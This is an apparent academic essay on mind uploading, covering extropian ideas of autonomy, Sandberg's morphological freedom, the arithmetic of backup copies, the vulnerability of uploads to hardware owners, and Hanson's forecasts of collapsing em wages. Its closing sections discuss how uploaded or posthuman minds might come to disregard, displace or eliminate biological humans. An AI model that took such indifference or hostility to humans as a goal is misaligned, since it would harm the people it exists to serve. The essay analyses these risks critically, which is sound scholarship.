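If an upload is conscious and is the same person as the original, that person has survived. The extropians wanted more than survival. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) listed uploading among the long-term ways of conquering death. He called for an unlimited lifespan and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what people could become. He listed politics and biology together because governments and ageing bodies can both stop people from living as they choose. More hoped that humans would turn themselves into posthumans, beings with far greater abilities, who would be "self-programming" and "potentially immortal".

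### The extropian idea of autonomy

More thought autonomy began with being left alone. He wrote that extropians did not want to rule others or be ruled, and that they rejected coercion even when it was meant to protect people from themselves. They wanted to judge for themselves whether an experiment on their own bodies was worth the risk, and to take responsibility if it went wrong.

More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, added a principle of self-direction, which he had been calling self-ownership and had also considered naming "Personal Autonomy". Self-direction means having clear purposes and enough self-control to act on them. More thought that evolution and culture leave people with competing desires, and that they have to choose among them. Someone who wants to stop drinking and can't has limited autonomy in this sense, even if nobody interferes with her.

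More softened his claims slightly over the years. In 1996 he wrote that longer lives "will" make people wiser and less reckless, but in 1998 he changed this to "may". He described lifespan as "unlimited" in 1996, "indefinite" in 1998 and "open-ended" in the 2003 version, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The 1998 text leaves out uploading, and More stated there that the principles did not endorse particular technologies.

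### A right to alter one's own body and mind

Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, turned the same attitude into a right to modify oneself as one wishes. He starts from the right to life and the right to seek happiness. People need freedom of action to pursue either, especially since they disagree about what happiness is. Someone whose body is under another person's control has to obey that person, so freedom requires a right to one's own body. If a person's happiness depends on changing her body, she has a right to change it. Sandberg extends this right to the brain because he thinks freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity.

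The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, described morphological freedom as an attempt to push liberal principles to their logical extreme. That is a fair account of Sandberg's method, since he begins with rights that most liberals accept. To turn it into an objection, a critic would still have to say which step in his argument fails.

Sandberg's best argument for a right to change one's body is that it also protects people from being changed against their will. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who do not want a cure. Under this right, the official may not force them. Sandberg expects people to defend the right more reliably if they also use it to get things they want. An upload might need the protection more than any patient does, because an employer could edit an uploaded worker's mind without surgery.

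The argument is harder to apply to uploads. Morphological freedom is a negative right, which means that others must not interfere but nobody has to help or pay. Non-interference is enough to keep a biological human breathing, but an upload stops running if nobody pays for its electricity. Sandberg also derives a right to property from the claim that humans cannot survive without their tools. If an upload runs on a rented computer, its right to its body conflicts with the computer owner's right to his tools, and Sandberg's reasoning supports both rights.

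### Bodies, speed and travel

An upload could not develop clogged arteries or cancer. But it might keep any mental damage it arrived with, since an accurate model of a brain with dementia would have dementia until someone learned to repair the model. Hanson suspected that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective time (time as the upload experiences it), an upload might go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. Investors could respond by training younger backups, but this would not help the old mind.

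Uploads could choose among robot bodies, simulated bodies, and distant bodies that they control over a fast connection while the brain stays in one place. Hanson expected uploads to differ from one another in size, reliability and speed far more than humans do, and thought some might seem like gods to the rest. Simulated worlds could take any form their inhabitants liked for leisure, but for work they would have to reflect the real objects, software or people involved.

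Hanson's most striking example is an upload with a body about 7 millimetres tall. He assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory to run at normal speed. He also assumed that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers that Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, designed on paper. The upload could then carry its own brain in its body, think and move about 260 times faster than a human, and use about 16 watts. The speed-up is close to the ratio of heights. A 1.8-metre adult is about 257 times taller than the upload, so the upload's leg travels only about 1/257 as far with each step.

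Hanson wrote that such uploads would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. A rough calculation supports him. If skin area shrinks with the square of height, each body would have about 30 square millimetres of surface and would give off its 16 watts at about 500 times the intensity of full sunlight. Hanson thought billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building with enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

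No one has built computers of this kind. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors. These would draw several megawatts, so the first uploads would not be small or cheap to run. Hanson's example is best read as a guess at what physics might allow much later.

An upload running at 260 times human speed would live 260 subjective years in every calendar year. It would also find slower people very dull, since a biological friend's one-minute story would seem to last more than four hours. A signal from London to New York and back, which takes about 70 milliseconds, would seem to take 18 seconds. Hanson noted that the Earth would feel bigger to fast uploads and that interest on savings would seem to arrive more slowly. He thought running very fast might not be worth the extra hardware cost at first, because most co-workers would still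 be human, but that it would become worthwhile once whole communities of uploads had settled on the same speed.

Hanson also expected uploads to travel over ordinary communication lines. This would require extra wiring to read a brain's state out of one machine and write it into another. At 100 gigabits a second, sending 10¹⁵ bits would take just under three hours. The traveller would need a compatible machine at the other end and somebody willing to run it. Someone would also have to delete the original or accept having two copies, and either choice raises the doubts about copying and identity again.

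### Changing one's own mind

The first uploads would not be the "self-programming" posthumans More describes. Hanson's procedure copies a brain without revealing how it works, so an early upload would understand its own mind no better than a biological human does. It could still experiment by saving a backup, trying the digital equivalent of a drug, and restoring the backup if the result was bad, an option biological patients don't have.

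This would help with self-direction, at least in simple cases. An upload who wanted to stop drinking could try out changes to the craving until one worked. In harder cases, the change alters the person who has to judge it. Someone who has removed her grief for her dead husband may see no reason to restore it, although her earlier self would have been horrified. In a talk about implants and genetic therapy, Sandberg reasonably set aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, along with mental illness, as problem cases for morphological freedom. But for uploads these changes matter most, and some could make an upload dangerous to other people.

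### The arithmetic of backups

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) distinguishes surviving by being many from surviving by being smart. Species usually survive by being many, since natural selection relies on numbers, while a single person has to be smart and avoid danger. Backups would let a person survive by being many as well.

Suppose an upload keeps n copies in different places. Each copy has a yearly chance p of being lost, the losses are independent, and technicians replace any missing copies at the end of the year. All the copies then disappear separately in the same year with probability pⁿ. There is also some chance, q, of an event that destroys them all at once. If both risks are small, then

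$$\text{yearly risk} \approx p^n + q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{expected life} \approx \frac{1}{p^n + q}.$$

The table uses p = 1 percent.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing them all separately | Expected life if q = 0 | Expected life if q = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years | 91 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 909 years |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 million years | 999 years |
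| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ years | 1,000 years |

The second copy makes the expected life ten times longer. The third adds 90 years, and all further copies together add about one year, because by then q accounts for almost the whole risk. Even with three copies and q at 0.1 percent, nearly one upload in ten would be lost within a century and half within about 700 years.

The value of q is only an illustration, but it can be compared with human death rates. A young adult in a rich country has very roughly one chance in a thousand of dying in a given year, so a biological human who stayed 25 for ever could also expect to live about 1,000 years. In calendar time, uploading would extend life more than a cure for ageing only if uploads could keep q below that level. An upload would depend on several human institutions, and few institutions have lasted 1,000 years.

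Research on ordinary data storage suggests where q would come from. In 2007, Kotla, Alvisi and Dahlin, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, listed threats to data stored for decades, including software bugs, malware, administrators' mistakes, malicious insiders, the failure of organisations, and disasters that strike a whole region. Most of these can hit copies in different buildings if the same company manages them or the same software runs them. Kotla and colleagues also cite figures showing that over 34 percent of companies failed to test their tape backups.

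Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked whether anyone could survive literally for ever. If each copy has a chance μ of being lost in a given year and there are N(t) copies in year t, the chance of never losing them all is

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \mu^{N(t)}\right).$$

With any fixed number of copies, P is zero, because even a tiny yearly risk of losing them all makes eventual loss certain. But Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number of copies needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time to keep P above zero. Suppose μ is 1 percent and the upload keeps one copy for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999, and so on. It then needs only seven copies after a million years, and its chance of lasting for ever is about 90 percent, with nearly all the risk in the first nine years.

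This result depends on the copies being independent. Sandberg and Armstrong show that partial dependence may not matter much, because if a fixed fraction of the copies always share the same fate, an upload can compensate by making proportionally more. But a risk that hits every copy and never shrinks towards zero makes eternal survival impossible. They expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. One source is the backup system, which might fail to notice a lost copy or replace it with a faulty one. Several independent backup systems would reduce that risk, but not the risk from a war or a change of government. Sandberg and Armstrong say that past a certain point, making more copies brings no further advantage.

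Restoring from a backup would also lose everything since the last save. An upload running at 260 times human speed that saved itself once a day could lose more than eight subjective months.

Extra copies can even make an upload less safe, because each one can be stolen. If every copy has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of theft, an upload with three copies can expect a theft about every 330 years, and one with ten copies about every 100 years. A lost copy is easy to replace, but a replacement doesn't undo a theft, because the thief still has the stolen copy and may run it.

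### What the owner of the hardware could do

Reading, changing, restarting or speeding up an uploaded mind requires access to the machine it runs on, and anyone with that access can do all of these things. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022), a philosophical study of emulated minds, builds on Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation. The emulation's survival might depend on hardware it doesn't control, and someone could copy it without leaving a trace.

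Chomanski adapts a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, in which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Vulnerability falls if there are more suppliers, the thing matters less, or rules limit what the supplier may do. An upload on a private server is vulnerable on all three counts because it needs computing power at every moment, one company may be the only supplier, and that company may be accountable to nobody. Chomanski compares this to the dependence of very small children, except that the upload has an adult's mind and may never outgrow its dependence.

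Hanson described several of these dangers in 1994. If pirates stole even a single copy of an upload, they could multiply it into millions of slaves and torture them into working in secret, and the torture would leave no physical evidence. He also worried that someone might try to change uploads' values with torture or the equivalent of drugs, restarting from the same point until it worked. An upload could use the same method voluntarily to stop drinking. Interrogators could reset an uploaded prisoner to the morning of her arrest each time she refused to talk, so unlike an ordinary prisoner, she would not remember what they had already tried.

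Uploads could lose their lives or independence without anyone being cruel to them. Hanson described copies that begin life owing the price of their own brains and bodies, and he expected some to run out of money and face "eviction". An evicted upload might be stored rather than deleted, since storing a mind would probably cost much less than running it. But a stored mind experiences nothing and depends on someone else to restart it. Hanson thought some uploads would come to regard the loss of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, though this would comfort only an upload with another copy still running.

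Much would therefore depend on who pays for the first uploads. On the Extropians list, Hanson (2000) forecast that most of them would be corporate projects. He assumed that running uploads would become cheaper than hiring humans while human labour was still valuable, and well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Robert Bradbury, another list member, objected that cheap enough hardware would take a while, that uploads would have to compete with technologically enhanced humans, and that the investment would be very risky until scientists understood the brain better. Hanson replied that almost anything that made humans more productive would do the same for uploads. He accepted most of Bradbury's other points but thought they did not contradict his premise.

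The part about cost looks sound. Schons's optimistic budget for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which almost no individual could afford. A government or a foundation might pay instead of a company, but someone other than the upload would still own the machine. It is much less certain that human labour will still be valuable by then, because artificial intelligence may arrive first.

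The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies lived, so they could choose to enslave them. A commenter there argued that if computers have no emotions, nobody needs to treat them like humans in law or morality. No test could prove the commenter wrong, because nothing can detect consciousness directly. Gizmodo warned in an article on the ethics of emulation that, without foresight, people might treat a successful human emulation as a non-entity.

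### Testing the remedies

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's proposed remedies: strict privacy, legal protection for the emulated person or ownership of the hardware, and technical measures such as encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant machines.

Owning its hardware would do the most to protect an upload's independence, because no outside owner could then switch it off. Hanson thought uploads worried about theft might prefer physical bodies with "skulls" that destroy themselves if anyone breaks in. Such a skull would make accidental death more likely, so its owner would want backups, which would need the same protection. An upload that owned its hardware would still have to buy electricity, spare parts and somewhere to put the machine. It would also need the legal capacity to own things, which it would lack if the law treated it as software and therefore as property.

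Encryption protects a mind well in storage or in transit. Protecting a running mind is harder, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before using it, and whoever controls the processor can then read it. Some cryptographic methods compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far slower than normal computing, and running a human brain already takes an enormous amount of computation. These methods would stop whoever controls the machine from reading an upload's thoughts, but not from turning the machine off. Encryption also creates a new way to die, because if one key unlocks every backup, losing it makes them all unreadable at once, which adds to q.

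Computer security could affect world politics as well as individual uploads. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with free software, but say openness might be more dangerous if computers cannot be made secure. An upload faces a more immediate danger, since a thief who took over its processor would control the equivalent of its body.

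Legal personhood would let an upload own property, sign contracts and go to court. The law could also treat deleting an upload as killing, and copying one without permission as a serious crime. These laws would be difficult to enforce, because police could find a captive copy only by inspecting computers, and the privacy that protects free uploads would also hide it. A thief could also send the copy to a country that does not recognise uploads as people.

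Chomanski has the more general worry that laws would not protect uploads well. He imagines a child born with an implant that lets one other person alter her moods and personality or kill her at the press of a button. This would be acceptable if everyone always acted justly and monstrous if everyone were a sadist, so in the real world it depends on what restrains the person with the button. Laws can restrain him, but ordinary, self-interested people write and enforce them. Chomanski notes that several studies found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he expects agencies in charge of uploads to do no better. He also doubts that voters would learn enough about uploads to hold those agencies to account.

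He prefers a competitive system in which uploads who earn money could hire protection agencies and leave any that served them badly, or choose their citizenship and pay taxes to the state that treated them best. If uploading preserves identity, people could sign a contract before being scanned. Rival agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated uploads, who would be potential customers.

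This would help uploads who already have some independence. An upload whose owner controls its pay and messages can't hire anyone, and one who works for bare subsistence has nothing to spend on protection. Leaving is also harder for software than for a person, because the old host can keep a copy. Chomanski's complaint about imperfect officials also applies to the staff of protection agencies, who would need access to the upload to guard it. Courts and police are imperfect too, but they still protect most people from murder most of the time. Uploads would probably need personhood before they could benefit from competition. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, Chomanski suggests allowing outsiders to sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same arrangement might suit captive or damaged human uploads.

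### Which freedoms come from the technology

If uploading works, some of what More wanted follows from the technology alone. A running program does not age, it can use many kinds of body, and people can copy it, send it and speed it up. All of this would also be true of an enslaved upload. A company could keep a captive worker alive for 1,000 years, in a body it chose, running at 260 times human speed.

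Whether an upload can decide any of this for itself depends on law and money. Hanson wrote that backups would bring near immortality "for those who could afford it", and the same condition applies to speed, bodies and travel. To modify itself, an upload would need exclusive control over who may edit its mind, as well as scientific knowledge that the copying procedure does not supply. More put being left alone at the centre of autonomy, but uploading does least to provide this and may even make it harder to get.

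A rich upload with legal rights and its own machines in several stable countries could plausibly be freer than any human has ever been. But one with no money or rights would be less free than almost any human alive now, because a biological human who loses her job, home and savings still has her own brain, which nobody else can copy, edit or repossess.

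## How cheap copying would change wages and values

An upload's freedom would depend largely on what it could earn, and Hanson expected most uploads to earn very little. If a company can copy a skilled worker for the price of a computer, it has little reason to pay her much more than the computer costs. Hanson derived this from ordinary supply and demand in a 1994 article, then argued that falling wages would change what uploads care about.

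Human wages have risen for a few centuries because total wealth has grown faster than population. Children take about two decades to raise and train, so a fast-growing economy can outpace population growth. Hanson pointed out that an upload copy can start work at once, without childhood or schooling. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and investors could pay for it. If the number of uploads grew faster than total wealth, wealth per head would fall.

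### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could even start in debt for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

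His argument is verbal, but a simple condition captures it. Let w be the yearly wage, s the yearly cost of running and living (including whatever comfort makes life acceptable), K the price of the hardware, and r the interest rate. Another copy can pay its way if

$$w \ge s + rK.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 10,000, K is 100,000 and r is 10 percent. Interest is then 10,000 a year, and the lowest workable wage is 20,000. If contract lawyers earn 120,000 when the first copy starts work, it has 100,000 left after living costs and interest, enough to repay the whole loan in a year. Other lenders and lawyers will notice, and each new copy will push the wage down a little until it reaches 20,000, when copying is no longer profitable.

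The number of copies depends on how much more legal work clients buy as it gets cheaper. If clients buy about 2 percent more for every 1 percent cut in price, cutting wages to one-sixth creates work for 36 times as many lawyers, who together earn six times as much as before. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) expected wages to collapse while total income rose across the whole economy, with population growing much faster than wages fell.

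A biological lawyer who needs 40,000 a year to live would have to leave the profession, as would any upload with expensive tastes. Hanson thought a large share of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman. The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, as long as some accepted and there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

He expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. Creative jobs might also last longer, since near-identical minds might do badly at them. Even a trade that no upload had learned would be at risk, because investors could pay for copies to learn it. Some copy families (all the uploads descended from one original person) might limit their numbers to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge more than it costs to copy a program.

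The argument holds only once K is small. The 20,000 graphics processors in Schons's estimate would cost about $500 million at $25,000 each. Interest at 10 percent would be $50 million a year, too much to justify copying a contract lawyer. Hardware costs would have to fall about 5,000-fold to reach the figure in the example, so the first uploads might exist for years without much effect on wages. This is consistent with Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, where Hanson dates the start of the upload era to when uploads become cheaper than humans for most jobs.

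### How fast selection could work

As the wage falls, fewer uploads think another copy worth making. The families that still do keep growing, and their values spread with them. Suppose one family's odds against everyone else (its numbers divided by theirs) double every month. Then

$$\text{odds after } t \text{ months} = 2^t \times \text{odds at the start}.$$

| Months | The family's share of all uploads |
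| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A family of copies that starts as one upload in a thousand would become a majority in ten months if it doubled every month and the number of other uploads stayed the same. The one-month doubling time is invented, and a real one would depend on factories, loans and how quickly employers could absorb new workers.

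Selection among biological humans is far slower. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in a thousand belonged to such a group, all their children stayed in it, and other couples had two children each, the group would become a majority after four to five generations. That is more than a century, long enough for the group's customs to change or its children to leave. Uploads would also pass on their values more reliably than parents do, since a new copy starts with all of the original's values.

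### The values Hanson expected to win

Hanson expected selection to favour the values that earned a copy family the highest long-run financial return, because money buys more copies. Families reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind. A family that copied itself excessively because it liked company would be larger for a while, but would eventually lose ground too because it wasted money on copies that did not earn enough. The winners would save and invest well, spend on training or rest when it paid, and give up "frills", meaning any consumption that did not contribute enough to productivity.

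They would also have little fear of losing a copy. Suppose a risky venture bankrupts nine copies in ten, but the tenth earns enough to pay for twenty successors. A family of 1,000 that sends every member into a separate venture of this kind loses about 900 and ends up with about 2,000, while a family that avoids such ventures because it regards each loss as a death stays at 1,000.

If the whole family staked everything on a single venture with the same odds, it would have a 90 percent chance of dying out. Hanson suggests in a footnote that selection should therefore make values roughly logarithmic in the returns of each short period. Under logarithmic values, a total loss is infinitely bad, which suits a family whose wealth multiplies from one period to the next. So selection would favour individuals who accept death readily and families that avoid risking everything at once.

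Having children would be a poor investment, since an employer could retrain an adult copy in less time than it takes to raise a child, though Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. He also expected investors to speed up selection by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, who would be most likely to repay.

### Moravec's minds without bodies

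A year before Hanson's article, *Extropy* had printed a bleaker account of competition among uploads. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes a far future in which uploads and artificial intelligences share a vast computer network. They trade discoveries, services and art for memory and computing time, which they need to stay alive. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

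An upload would start at a severe disadvantage to an artificial intelligence, because a human mind needs the illusion of a body to stay sane. Moravec estimated that a brain would fit in 10¹⁵ bits, and that simulating its body and surroundings might take a thousand times more. On those figures, the simulation would take up about 99.9 percent of an upload's memory. An artificial intelligence would also handle data directly, while an upload would have to translate it into something it could see or touch, so that an accounting entry might appear as a gold coin.

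Moravec expected uploads to economise in stages. They would first replace their simulated bodies, and the parts of their minds that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that supplied only the details they noticed. They would still be slower than the artificial intelligences, so they would then buy better modules from the AIs for their innermost thinking. Moravec thought the resulting mind could no longer be considered human, even though each purchase might look sensible.

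The lawyer in Hanson's example stays recognisably human because Hanson assumes that nobody yet knows how to redesign a mind or build an artificial one of equal ability. He says either advance would end the upload era. Moravec assumes both in his essay, so the two accounts could be true of different periods.

Bostrom discussed similar dangers in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay that cites Hanson throughout. In Hanson and Hughes, a 2006 email debate, the bioethicist James Hughes summarises the essay as describing two bad outcomes. In one, people might outsource their knowledge, memories and personality until only a shallow "executive-module" remained of each. In the other, which Bostrom calls "all work and no fun", people who gave up everything that makes life meaningful might outcompete those who did not. Bostrom worries that competition could remove what people value in life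 even if nobody intended it.

### What *The Age of Em* changed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) develops the scenario at book length and calls an upload an "em", short for emulation. In 1994 he had attributed the fall in wages mainly to the few uploads willing to work for the least, but the book puts more weight on competition among many suppliers. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once developers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

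Lives would differ greatly across that range. If hardware and utilities cost 20,000 a year, the wage could be anywhere from about 20,000 to nearly 80,000. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) considers whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50. With costs of 20,000, that would leave 200 or 10,000 a year to spare. Even the poorest need not be hungry, ill or in pain, because comfort in a simulated world would cost little compared with running the brain.

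In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the wage into three parts:

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + m$$

Here h is the cost of running the hardware, T the cost of training one em for the job, n the number of trained copies who share that cost, and m the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Training that costs 10 million adds 10 to the career cost of each copy if a million copies share it, but 100,000 if only 100 do, so rare specialists would cost more.

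Hanson also raised his estimate of how many people would supply the copies. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs, in 2012 he put the number at about 300 people, and in the book most wages go to 1,000 families of copies. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that each family might have billions or even trillions of members. Hanson expected the people who were copied to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions.

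Copies that last no longer than a day, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day, whereas a spur that works eight hours and then ends needs it for a third as long. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, which makes indifference to losing a copy very profitable, although the employer loses whatever the spur learned on the job.

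In a 2012 talk, Hanson describes a plumber who makes 1,000 copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The remaining plumber enjoys the rest of the day and remembers a life of two-hour working days, although he and his copies spend about 99 percent of their combined hours working.

An em that didn't want to end could retire at a slow speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an example where running at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running at a thousandth of that speed would cost 10 cents a year, which the interest on $10 of savings could pay at a rate of 1 percent. The retiree would experience about one week every twenty years and would depend on civilisation staying peaceful.

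In the book, Hanson forecasts that the em economy might double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass in machines, and on how growth sped up in earlier eras. Doubling every month for two years would multiply the economy about 17 million times. Caplan objected on Econlib in 2016 that this forecast requires extraordinary evidence, which he said Hanson does not have. But in another Econlib post, he accepted the wage argument. He thought the theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence had failed for biological humans for centuries, but would apply if people could copy minds like software.

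Caplan is right to separate the two claims, because wages could fall to the copying floor in an economy that grew slowly. Very fast growth would even raise the floor, since interest rates tend to rise with growth. If the economy doubled every month, a matching interest rate would be about 830 percent a year, before compounding. At that rate, the hardware in the lawyer example would have to cost about 1,200 instead of 100,000 to keep the yearly interest at 10,000. Hanson expects computers to improve much faster in such an economy, but the lowest wages he predicts depend on that improvement.

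### Whether governments could limit copying

Hughes attacked the 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as a "dismal, elitist utopia". In the debate that followed, he argued that low wages were a political choice. He said governments could restrict how many copies each upload made and set a minimum wage. They could also cap working hours, or require every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its processing time on itself.

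Hanson replied that any rule that raised wages far above the cost of hardware would do so by preventing most uploads from existing, and that people would be very tempted to break it. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the legal wage is $100. Someone starting a business that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally, but could run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies presumably wouldn't report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product required. Enforcement would also have to be global, because uploads could work for less in any country without a minimum wage. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages more than tenfold.

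Hughes accepted the need for global governance but was more hopeful about enforcement. He compared it to enforcing speed limits, which is expensive with police officers but cheap with electronic trackers, and thought voters could decide how much surveillance they would tolerate. He and Hanson also disagreed about whether a limit would harm anyone. Hanson thinks creating a life worth living is good, so a ban on billions of copies would be a great moral loss, while Hughes thinks people who do not yet exist have no rights.

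Hanson's example applies best to a mature technology. Hardware that costs $1 a year is easy to hide, but the data centre an early upload would need is not, so governments would have their best chance of controlling copying at the beginning. Hanson accepts in the book that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, although he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He forecasts what would happen without such coordination. He told Hughes that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first, and that doing so does not mean they recommend it.

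### Whether human values could resist

Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages today. He replies that typical values matter little when the economy can fill its jobs with copies of the exceptions. That answers the objection about wages, but it doesn't show that values would keep changing. Exact copying produces no new values, so once the most willing families of copies have taken over, further selection depends on uploads changing with age or adapting to hard conditions. Hanson suggested that members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another, as he believed identical twins do when they grow up together. This is weak evidence for rapid change, and selection might still stop at unusual but recognisable humans.

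Other critics thought Hanson's uploads were too human. On Econlib, Caplan asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's ems work about 12 hours a day, but he also expects them to be more likely than people today to be married, religious and extraverted, because he associates those traits with productivity. Alexander, whose review accepts most of the book's economics, expected engineers to remove the sex drive almost immediately and to drug ems until they thought about nothing but work.

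In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that many apparent distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, even if they are already motivated. Letting their minds wander helps them notice problems they would miss while focused, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which matter at work. He thinks engineers would do better to repair and reuse these old traits than to discard them.

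A commenter on the same page replied that a company would surely adopt an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. This is a good point because, in Hanson's own model, a slightly cheaper copy can take over a whole trade. Hanson shows that many human traits are useful in workers today, but he can't show that nobody will find a cheaper substitute. His book avoids the problem by assuming that engineers understand brains too poorly to make more than limited adjustments. The better they understood brains, the more his world would resemble Moravec's.

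### If artificial intelligence comes first

The scenario needs a period in which uploads can do work that other software can't. In the io9 interview, Hanson said he had asked experienced artificial intelligence researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, so he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries. *The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability.

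Progress since then has been far faster than those answers implied, while even Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is in the late 2040s, so the order of events that Hanson assumed now looks unlikely. The profession he used as an example illustrates the problem, because he suggests in a footnote to the 1994 article that the computers of the day might already be able to run an artificially intelligent contract lawyer.

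If an artificial lawyer costs less than s + rK a year, clients won't pay an upload enough to cover its costs. No investor would lend money for a copy, so the population explosion would not happen, at least for commercial reasons. People might still upload themselves to live longer, but they would need savings or support, or would have to alter their minds to compete, as Moravec expected.

Hanson's best reply is that even a short era would be long for the uploads living through it. He guesses that the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but with a typical em running 1,000 times faster than a human, uploads would experience 1,000 to 2,000 years of history. This is a reason to think a brief upload era would matter, but it doesn't help if the era never happens.

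### What biological humans would lose

If uploads came first and nobody restricted copying, most biological humans could no longer support themselves by working. Hanson told io9 that a few might find jobs as servants, serving as status symbols for the rich. Biological humans would also become a tiny minority, even if their numbers never fell. Hanson advised people who did not want to be copied in large numbers to expect descendants who were "rich but marginalized". Those descendants would be rich only if they owned enough capital to replace their wages.

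None of this gives uploads a reason to hurt anyone. Biological humans who have lost their jobs no longer compete with uploads, and Hanson thought uploads who lived and traded among humans would be unlikely to revolt. But the selection he describes would not favour kindness to humans either. Suppose two copy families each double every month by reinvesting everything they earn, and one then starts giving a tenth of that money to unemployed humans. Its growth rate falls by a tenth, so its size relative to the other family halves every ten months. Competition would eliminate such gifts unless the law required them or customers rewarded them. Most uploads might then be indifferent to biological humans, which would be dangerous if humans held land or used electricity that the uploads wanted.

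## How uploaded minds could come to harm biological humans

In November 1997 Douglas Whitworth, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that machines might soon ask who needs people. Sandberg replied that people had better think about how to be needed, and said he planned to integrate himself into the machines' infrastructure. Over the next two years, members of the list suggested that uploads or other posthumans might kill the humans who stayed behind out of hatred. They also described how this could happen without malice. Posthumans might overlook humans, want the land and energy that humans live on, or decide that something else mattered more than human lives.

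The people who described these dangers did not want them to happen. Sandberg doubted that any extropian thought eradicating humans would be a good thing, and Leitl, whose forecasts were among the grimmest, wrote that he would be "deliriously happy" to survive the singularity. They were arguing with optimists such as Brent Allsop, who expected a world of plenty, with gods and machines waiting to do whatever people needed. A member who signed himself Berrie hoped that respect for every form of life would grow with intelligence. Sandberg thought this possible, but asked whether Berrie would literally bet his life on it. Sandberg added that even if posthumans with an IQ of 5,000 were utterly benign, those with an IQ of 500 would come first and might be nasty.

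### Hatred and fear

Michael Lorrey argued that the first posthumans would probably be very intelligent people, many of whom had been persecuted as children. He thought that at least one, and perhaps many, would therefore despise ordinary people, and opponents of technology even more. They would use their new powers to eliminate the people they hated, or forcibly turn them into the kind of people those enemies had once looked down on. Lorrey regarded forced conversion as a way to get rid of people without killing them. He also expected opponents of the transition to form terrorist groups.

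An accurate upload would keep any grudges its original held. Lorrey gave no evidence that early posthumans would hold murderous grudges, but he needs to be right about only one of them. If each of 100 early uploads independently had a 1 percent chance of hating humanity enough to attack it, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 percent. However, whoever paid for the first uploads would choose whom to copy. A company that had spent tens of billions of dollars would have good reason to reject anyone who talked about revenge.

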